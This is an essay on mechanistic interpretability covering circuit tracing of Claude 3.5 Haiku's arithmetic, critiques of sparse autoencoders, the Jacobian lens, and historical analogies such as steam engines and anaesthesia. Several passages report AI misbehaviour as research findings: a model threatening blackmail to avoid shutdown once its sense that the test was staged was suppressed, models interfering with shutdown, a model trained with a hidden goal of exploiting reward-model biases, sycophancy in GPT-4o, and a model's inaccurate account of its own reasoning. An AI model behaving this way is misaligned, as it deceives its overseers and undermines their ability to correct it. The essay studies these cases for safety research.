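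The hardness proofs concern the worst case, which includes networks constructed to be difficult, so they don't show that trained networks are difficult too. Training is also hard in the worst case. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain three-neuron network can fit a given set of examples. Gradient descent still trains networks with billions of parameters, because it doesn't have to solve every possible case or find the best weights.

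The same may be true of circuits. Arora and colleagues find small circuits in trained language models by using gradients to estimate which neurons matter, instead of testing every group. These circuits may not be the smallest possible, but a circuit of 120 neurons can be as useful as one of 100.

Adolfi and colleagues analysed the worst case because little is known about which networks are easy to search. They also argue that practice supports their pessimism, since different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit researchers find can depend heavily on how they measure performance and where they set the threshold. These problems are serious, but they could come from poor methods or unclear definitions as well as from the mathematical difficulty of the search.

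### Understanding a part without the whole

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) says that people tend to treat interpretability as either easy or impossible, but he thinks it may just be very hard. He says that biology is difficult too, and nobody concludes from this that people can't understand cells. He expects decoding an interesting network to be harder than decoding the Linux kernel, the complicated core of many operating systems, with no prior knowledge of it. He plans to understand small portions of a network rigorously and gradually extend them.

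Biology shows that people can understand a system without having one short description of it. Biologists know how cells copy DNA and build proteins, although no paragraph explains a whole cell. But their knowledge is partial, so drugs can have side effects that nobody expected, and partial knowledge of a network could leave similar surprises. Olah warns that unknown behaviour could suddenly appear unless researchers solve the problem of superposition. Park criticises the circuits and features found so far as fragments rather than a theory of the whole.

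A long explanation could also be useful if a computer can search it. The 640 million words about Large 3's neurons would take up only a few gigabytes. Linux developers work this way. Nobody remembers the tens of millions of lines in the kernel, but a developer can find the few that cause a particular fault. Searching works only if most questions involve few parts. If hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to a single token, as inneratom-ai's measurements suggest, even a perfect search might return more than anyone can use.

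For many purposes, a compact account of one behaviour is enough. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found has a simple description, from which they correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a less encouraging case from 2023, in which DeepMind researchers studied Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, for months before finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components did the job less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete even for that task.

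We can sometimes explain the behavior we care about in a system briefly, even if explaining everything the system does would take far longer. For example, the pressure of air in a sealed container is proportional to its absolute temperature, so heating the air from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%. Someone worried that the container might burst can use this law without tracking the molecules.

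Hendrycks and Hiscott accept explanations of this kind, but they object to building an explanation up from individual neurons and circuits. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks and colleagues have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. *The limited upside of interpretability* claims that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it, but it too accepts that simplified models might make reliable predictions of limited scope.

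The gas law works without describing each molecule because the differences between molecules average out. Whether the details of a network can be ignored in the same way depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how a model usually matches quotation marks can ignore nearly all the facts the model has learned. But suppose that training has left a model with a tendency to write faulty code whenever a particular company's name appears. This exception might take up as little of the network as a single fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and a description of the model's usual behaviour would omit it. To rule out every such exception, researchers would need a guarantee that covers all inputs or a search that reliably finds the dangerous inputs.

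## How much of a large model current methods explain

Researchers have had some success in explaining single answers, though nobody has yet searched a whole language model for hidden exceptions. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that trace how one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrives at particular outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to rhyming poems, medical questions and small sums, among other things. One of the sums, 36 + 59, is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

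### A readable stand-in for the model

The researchers didn't try to read Haiku's own neurons. They trained a second network to imitate its feed-forward steps, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations from itself. This network, a cross-layer transcoder, instead takes the vector that enters a feed-forward step and predicts what comes out. Each feature can also contribute to the predictions for all later layers. The predicted output of layer *n* is

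$$\hat{y}_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{k \to n}\, a_k$$

where *a* lists the activations of the features in layer *k*, and *W* is a table of parameters that converts them into a contribution to layer *n*. Training reduces the squared prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 of them are active for each token.

A replacement model is a copy of Haiku with these features in place of its neurons. It doesn't match Haiku exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add corrections, called "error nodes", that make up the difference. They also copy the attention shares from Haiku's run on that prompt. With these additions, the replacement model gives the same output as Haiku. The corrections guarantee this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

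Once the attention shares are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. Each contribution is an activation times a connection weight. Suppose a feature receives one input with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, and another with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −0.4. The contributions are 1.2 and −0.2, so the feature is active mainly because of the first input. An attribution graph shows every active feature as a point and every contribution as an arrow.

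Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. The researchers then label the features and group related ones by hand.

### Two routes to 95

The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active.

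Lindsey and colleagues describe two parallel paths in the graph. One path estimates the size of the answer. It contains a feature for adding something near 57, then one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, then one for a sum near 92. The other path ignores size and works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues count three paths, because they separate a moderately precise estimate of the size from a rougher one.)

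The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in an addition table. This intermediate step is useful because a single feature cannot detect only a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up the contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. To detect a sum of 5, it would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the two pairs of totals add up to the same amount. If both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

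The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of one group of features at a time:

| Features reversed | Effect on Haiku |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path is suppressed, the size path mostly survives, and the answer is 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The answer is 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size path is suppressed and the last-digit path survives |
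| The table entry for "6 and 9" | The probability spreads over a range of about five answers |

The answer 98 has the right tens digit, and its last digit is that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. So the tests are good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately, but it is less certain exactly how the model computes the last digit.

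The best evidence comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for "6 and 9" was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicted that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as their account implies. Unlike that of the "Donkey Kong transistor", this feature's description held in cases the researchers had not used to find it.

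The result explains one output and part of an algorithm. A programmer could use it to write an adder that estimates a sum, looks up the last digit and picks the nearest number that fits. This would work as long as the estimate was always off by less than 5, but the program would have no way to detect when addition is needed. Lindsey and colleagues leave for future work how Haiku detects this in a citation or a table of measurements.

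Another description of the algorithm may be just as good. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in language models by looking for waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition, and found a version of the Clock method. Ameisen and colleagues consider this account largely consistent with their own, and say their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

### The model's own account

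When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for the longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes reduced the loss, so training did not require its explanations to match how it adds.

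An incomplete graph can't prove that Haiku never carries a 1. But the reply would not have helped anyone predict the answer 98. It correctly justifies the result, so a reader can use it to check the sum, but it poorly describes how the network produced that result.

### What the graphs cover and leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They are judging a method they developed, and their published examples all come from the successful quarter. They write that even in the successful cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms, so the estimate doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of the model.

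Ameisen and colleagues report other figures, some of them for a small 18-layer model that they used for testing:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with satisfying insight | Haiku | about 25% |
| Average error in imitating the feed-forward steps | Haiku | 21.7% |
| Average error in imitating the feed-forward steps | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Same next token from the replacement model without corrections | 18-layer model | 50% |

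The last figure comes from a fairly hard test, on cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. None of the figures can be converted into a share of the model that people understand, because a feature can help imitate a feed-forward step very accurately even if no one knows what it stands for. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job describes the parts but not how they work together.

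Some omissions follow from the design. Because the researchers copy the attention shares, a graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the induction mechanism that found it, even though researchers had already explained that mechanism in smaller models. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose option B because something had marked it as correct, but not how the model connected the war with 1945.

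In other cases the corrections dominate. When a prompt asked for malicious software in a jumble of capital and lowercase letters, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every point on those words was an error node. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about misuse, because people who attack models often use unusual text.

A graph also shows only active features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and the name of a famous person turns them off. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know what kept these features inactive.

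Features can be hard to label even when the dictionary contains them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. The dictionary had divided "say *during*" into narrower features, which researchers have to regroup by hand. When they labelled the addition features from ordinary text alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as labelling the "6 and 9" feature as one that detects any sum ending in 5. They could correct these mistakes by testing every two-digit sum, but there is no such complete list of cases for a feature involved in refusing requests.

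They also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changes in the real model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, where 1 means identical rankings. But errors grow from layer to layer, so predictions about distant layers are much worse.

For these reasons, the method cannot guarantee that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem would be only modest evidence of safety, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

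### Four checks on explanations

The interventions on 36 + 59 are a strong test of one explanation, but researchers often accept weaker evidence, such as features that look meaningful or a circuit that gives the right outputs. Several groups have tested whether such evidence could also support a wrong explanation.

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, including a network's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the seed. When each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features from one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. An older type of sparse autoencoder learned more consistent features across seeds.

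Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary's features are a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. If they were a complete list, the other 70% should also have reappeared. Two dictionaries can divide the same content differently and both be accurate. A safety team that finds no feature for deception should therefore at least train another dictionary with a different seed.

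A method for finding what a network has learned should find much less in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each.

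A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. It then used the description to decide whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. In the largest model, the results for random and trained networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the score fell to near chance.

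The high scores in the control may come from the input tokens. A random network still receives the same vector for "Thursday" every time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "Thursday", and a language model can describe it correctly. But Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The experiment shows that an accurate description of when a feature is active isn't evidence that training created the feature. It doesn't undermine the account of 36 + 59, which also rests on changing the features and observing how the answers change.

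In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every possible explanation. One network learned XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that always gave the right output. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average, which made over 45,000 explanations that passed the same test.

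XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide very little evidence for choosing between explanations. A language model can provide much more evidence, but it also contains vastly more possible circuits. Many studies of circuits have stopped at one that reproduces the right answers, and the result is a good reason to go further. Further interventions can rule out rival explanations, though Méloux and colleagues found that tests based on matching a proposed algorithm to the network's internal states also left several candidates. They suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them change it. Such an explanation is enough for correcting an error, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the network follows.

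**Simpler methods.** In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways to detect a concept in a model's activations and ways to steer the model, which here means making it write about the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. A good way to detect the concept was to subtract the average activations for texts without it from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. A later paper disputes this and reports that they can outperform simple methods at steering.

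A tool can describe a network well and still be a clumsy way to control it, so this comparison weakens the case for sparse autoencoders as tools more than as descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, is closer to the question of description. They fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values, such as the directions of the features, so that training couldn't learn them. These crippled versions did almost as well as normal ones:

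| Test | Normal | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers also created artificial activations from known features. Sparse autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 9% of the features. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a good reconstruction reveals a network's real components, although artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways.

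### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Results like these have led to talk of a crisis in interpretability. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who helped to write *AxBench*, thinks sceptics should assess the field claim by claim instead of dismissing it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the view that large networks can't be understood. He points out that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and argues that they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand.

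He answers the complaint that the field has produced nothing useful by giving examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network responds to and used it to build one of the best image classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve a different type of language model.

But Potts concedes that he knows of no clear success in safety, the area that matters most to many people in the field. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's circuits played no part. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on aggressive testing of its behaviour in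 the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

His comparison with biology gives reason for hope about what people may eventually learn, but it doesn't address the four checks for telling a good explanation from a bad one. Biologists worked for a long time with wrong explanations that fitted their evidence. Potts accepts part of this criticism and asks the field for deeper theory and for studies of problems people care about.

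### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked only for activity that could affect the words a model might produce, rather than dividing all of its activity into features.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the same calculus as training, but measures the effect of changing an activation instead of a weight. For each layer, a program calculates how a small change in the vector at one position would alter the final vectors at that position and all later ones. It averages the results over a thousand texts to get a table *J*. The lens then turns any vector *h* from that layer into a list of probabilities for tokens:

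$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W \cdot \text{norm}(J h)\big)$$

Here *norm* rescales the vector, and *W* is the table the model uses to score tokens at the last step. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the words that this activity tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to use a word from the word's role in one particular text.

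In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four prompts, and the model named China's capital, language, continent and currency. This is better evidence than a single success, since the same change had the predicted effect on four questions.

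The researchers call these patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic, it can hold only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step problems fell to near zero, and it wrote worse summaries and rhymes than a much smaller model.

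One test shows that some of the model's computation lies outside the J-space. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens can therefore explain some outputs and reveal steps of a procedure, but it explains little about how a model produces grammatical Spanish.

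The finding may also help explain Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. If a network can't report most of its activity, it may give a plausible answer about its methods that isn't based on that activity. Neither study tests whether the addition features lie outside the J-space, so this is only a possibility. The lens has shown intermediate results in mental arithmetic, such as "nine" and then "seven" for 3² − 2.

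Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It covers only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness in which a small shared channel broadcasts information to the rest of the brain. The practical results don't depend on whether this comparison with the brain is right. Anthropic invited outside experts, including two of the theory's developers, to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The company also released its code, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

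Anthropic has already used the lens to examine a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. The model never blackmailed the executive, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the original test was therefore not a reliable indicator of how it would behave in a situation it didn't represent as staged.

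### Ambitious and pragmatic research

The survey by Barez and colleagues sorts interpretability research into six directions. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete account of a network's mechanisms. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method works. Researchers in the other four directions study how structure develops during training, trace behaviour to its causes over time, train models to report on themselves, or automate interpretability research.

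Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards the pragmatic approach. In March 2025, it reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it gave research on autoencoders lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues wrote that the attempt to reverse-engineer whole models had made too little progress towards its near-term goals, and proposed working on tasks directly linked to safety.

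An earlier study by Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan illustrates this approach. Other researchers had reported that language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Nanda and Rajamanoharan read the reasoning text of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told the model clearly that shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering. They explained the behaviour and tested their explanation without examining the model's activations.

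Task-focused work can predict a model's behaviour and explain particular outputs sooner than a full decoding would. It can't uncover the model's algorithm unless a task requires it. For example, a classifier may detect harmful requests very accurately without showing how the model recognises harm. The effort to decode models fully was only a few years old when DeepMind turned away from it, which is a short time for such an ambitious goal.

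Barez and colleagues centre their survey on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss. Because studies in the field lack a common standard, they propose judging mechanistic claims on five dimensions. One risk they list is false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation. They think mechanistic interpretability should be one method among many.

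### AI agents as readers

People can't label millions of features by hand. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write short descriptions of neurons and features, and other models to test those descriptions. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still found labels written by people more reliable. A year later, Tigges and colleagues used agents that could also run experiments.

Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. These included odd biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even where the biases were irrelevant. When they suppressed the features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested second poem, a typical symptom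 of the biases, fell from about 48% to 12%.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same kind of model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. These answers could be checked because people had planted the flaw, whereas nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has a flaw to find.

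An agent's report can help people predict or correct a model's behavior, but readers understand only as much of the model as the report conveys. Ameisen and colleagues remark that features may one day need to be readable only by AI systems. People would then rely on one poorly understood network to explain another, and would have to judge the explanations by how well they predict the model's behavior. Heap and colleagues showed why a high score from a language model isn't enough to validate an explanation. A more informative test would include models with and without planted flaws, and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

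## Building without understanding in earlier technologies

People relied on technologies they couldn't explain long before neural networks. Yet Amodei called the lack of understanding in AI essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He contrasted AI with ordinary software, and in a footnote he listed systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes, human evolution and brain development. Neither comparison covers older technologies such as engines and drugs. In July 2026 Park wrote that AI systems are becoming more opaque than any technology in history, but didn't compare their opacity with that of any particular earlier technology.

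On a weak reading, the claim means that people have never before had a useful technology without a theory of why it works. On a strong reading, it means that makers have never before known so little about what the parts of their own product do. Four older technologies give different answers:

| Technology | Did the makers choose the parts? | What could they predict? | How did an explanation arrive? | What did it make possible? |
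|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, from 1712 | Yes, each for a purpose | The force on the piston, but not the least coal an engine could burn | From a theory of heat, between 1824 and the 1850s | A limit on the efficiency of every heat engine |
| General anaesthesia, from 1846 | They chose the drug, but not the parts of the body it acts on | From about 1900, the rough strength of a new gas | Slowly, from experiments on proteins and mice, and it is still incomplete | Less than the other explanations so far |
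| Aspirin, from 1899 | They chose the molecule, but not the parts of the body it acts on | That it would relieve pain and fever | From an experiment on lung tissue in 1971 | Drugs aimed at a particular enzyme |
| Selective breeding, from prehistory | No, they chose only which animals or plants reproduced | That offspring would tend to resemble their parents | From experiments on peas, published in 1866 and ignored until 1900 | Genetic tests and planned hybrids |

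### Steam before thermodynamics

In 1712, Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, set up a steam engine near Birmingham to pump water out of a mine. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder, then a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum under the piston, so the air above pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod.

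Newcomen knew what every part of his steam engine was for. The historian Eugene Ferguson writes in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* that observers could understand the engine once someone explained it. Anyone who knew about air pressure could calculate how much it could lift. The piston was 53 cm across and the vacuum created a pressure difference of about half an atmosphere, so the engine could lift about 1.1 tonnes.

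Ferguson considers the seventeenth-century research on air pressure a prerequisite for Newcomen's steam engine. Anton Howes, in *The origins of the steam engine*, points out that people were building devices powered by steam and heat long before that research. Both can be right, because the earlier devices were much simpler than Newcomen's.

Newcomen had no theory of heat, so he couldn't know how much coal an engine had to burn. His engine cooled the cylinder at every stroke, and the next load of steam had to heat it again. James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, began repairing a small teaching model of the engine in 1763. After two years of study, he thought of condensing the steam in a separate chamber so that the cylinder could stay hot. According to Ferguson, Watt's engine was twice as efficient as the best Newcomen engine.

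Other engineers were less successful without a theory. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how Arthur Woolf tried to build a two-cylinder steam engine in the early 1800s. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere. If he meant 20 pounds above atmospheric pressure, the ordinary gas law gives only about 2.4 times. Woolf made the first cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed, he looked for a leak that didn't exist.

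In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by chance" (quoted on Quotewise). He compared the engine to a water wheel, in which water does work by falling. In his view, heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one. He wrongly treated heat as a fluid that passes through the engine without any loss. Kostic (2025), in *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions'*, explains that the mistake was easy to make because the engines of the time were less than 5% efficient, so measurements were not accurate enough to show a difference between the heat going in and the heat coming out.

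Carnot's main conclusion survived the mistake. The most work that anyone can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses. Later physicists put this into a formula, with temperatures in kelvin:

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), the limit is 16%. Steam at 160 pounds per square inch is about 188 °C, which raises the limit to 32%. Engineers could tell from the formula that they should aim for hotter steam, and how much they could hope to gain.

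Engineers were recording what happened inside a steam engine's cylinder decades before there was a theory of how heat produces work. In 1796, Watt's employee John Southern attached a pencil to a pressure gauge and made a sheet of paper move with the piston, so that the pencil drew a closed curve in each cycle. In 1834, Émile Clapeyron showed that the area inside the curve corresponds to the work in Carnot's theory. Engineers had used the curves to measure an engine's power, but the curves alone didn't give them a theory of heat.

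The theory also took a long time to reach the people who could use it. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013) credits William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, with making Carnot's book known to scientists in 1849. From 1850, Rudolf Clausius used Carnot's principle to formulate the second law of thermodynamics, the subject of *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025). In Glasgow, the engineering professor Macquorn Rankine taught the new science to shipbuilders, including John Elder, whose two-cylinder engine for the *Valparaiso* burned 25% less coal than an equivalent single-cylinder engine. A typical ocean steamship of the early 1860s used 2.3 kg of coal per horsepower per hour, while the best engines of about 1890 used 0.7 kg. Theory was not the only cause of this improvement, since engineers had tried high pressures and double cylinders before the theory existed, but it explained why these designs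 could work.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in October 2026 that the present ignorance about AI has a precedent in the steam engine. For a long time, he wrote, people understood only that steam engines worked, and scientific inquiry eventually led to thermodynamics. He regards mechanistic interpretability as the similar inquiry for neural networks.

Ball's comparison holds for theory, since engineers used steam for more than a century before thermodynamics, but it fails for individual parts. Newcomen could say what would go wrong if a valve stuck and which piece to replace, while the developers of a language model can rarely do that for a neuron. Ball's analogy with interpretability is also slightly inaccurate, because thermodynamics set limits on all engines at once and didn't explain what a valve was for. Its closest counterpart in AI would be a general theory of learning, which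 researchers also still lack.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Aspirin is salicylic acid, an older remedy for fever and pain, with a small group of atoms called an acetyl group attached. Bayer's chemists knew this structure but didn't know how the drug worked in the body.

In 1971, John Vane, a pharmacologist in London, found the main way aspirin works. Tissue from a guinea pig's lung can turn a fatty acid into prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. The more aspirin Vane added to the tissue, the less prostaglandin it made. Other researchers later showed that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins by transferring an acetyl group to it.

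The explanation accounted for several effects. Platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, need the same enzyme and can't make a new supply, so one small dose affects a platelet for the rest of its roughly ten-day life. This is why a low daily dose can help prevent heart attacks. Researchers also discovered a second form of the enzyme, and drug companies designed painkillers to block this form and spare the one that protects the stomach. One of these, Vioxx, went on sale in 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so knowing a drug's target didn't reveal everything the drug would do.

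General anaesthesia is an old technology that is still not fully understood. In October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether vapour before an operation in Boston, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it too. They couldn't predict which patients an anaesthetic would harm. In January 1848, a fifteen-year-old girl in England, Hannah Greener, died after inhaling chloroform for an operation to remove a toenail.

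Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that an anaesthetic is stronger the better it dissolves in olive oil. The rule is surprisingly accurate. Halothane dissolves in oil about 160 times as well as nitrous oxide (laughing gas), and a halothane concentration of 0.75% stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts the skin. The rule therefore predicts that nitrous oxide would need a concentration of about 120%. The measured figure is about 104%, so nitrous oxide alone isn't strong enough to do this at normal pressure. Like the smooth curves that predict how a language model's loss will fall as the model grows, the rule lets people forecast an overall quantity without knowing the mechanism.

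The oil rule predicts well, and for decades it was taken as evidence that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb cast doubt on this explanation by showing that anaesthetics also inhibit a firefly protein, with no fat present, at concentrations that match their strength in animals. In 2003, other researchers changed one amino acid in a protein in mice, and two common anaesthetics no longer stopped the mice from reacting to pain. This is strong evidence that the drugs act on that protein, but researchers still don't fully know how effects on such proteins produce unconsciousness.

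Doctors made anaesthesia much safer without fully understanding how it works. They learned doses by experience, and they now monitor each patient's breathing, pulse and blood oxygen throughout an operation. This is the best historical argument for using a technology that people don't fully understand. But the safety of anaesthesia depends on a trained specialist who stays with the patient and can respond within seconds, and most conversations with a language model have no such supervisor.

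Both kinds of drug are counterexamples to the claim that useful technologies have always come with a theory. They are less useful as examples of makers who don't understand the parts of their own products, because Bayer knew what was in its tablets and the unexplained mechanism was in the human body.

### Breeding without genes

Selective breeding comes closer to the strong reading. A breeder judges animals by their results and lets the best ones reproduce, without choosing any gene. Training similarly changes a network's weights according to a score, without anyone choosing what each neuron will do.

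In the eighteenth century, Robert Bakewell, a farmer in Leicestershire, turned selective breeding into a business. He mated close relatives to fix the traits he wanted in his sheep, and he rented his rams to other farmers, which let him compare the rams by their offspring. He produced a new breed that put on meat quickly. But in 1859 Charles Darwin still wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that the laws of inheritance were "quite unknown". Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas seven years later, and other biologists ignored them until 1900.

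Breeders can even make numerical forecasts without identifying a gene. In the twentieth century, statisticians gave them a simple formula:

$$\text{change in the next generation} = h^2 \times S$$

The predicted gain in one generation is *h²S*, where *S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average and *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation between animals that parents reliably pass on. If a farmer breeds from sheep that are 10 kg heavier than average and the heritability is 0.3, the lambs should grow up to be about 3 kg heavier than the previous generation's average. The farmer can't learn from the formula which genes have changed or what else they do.

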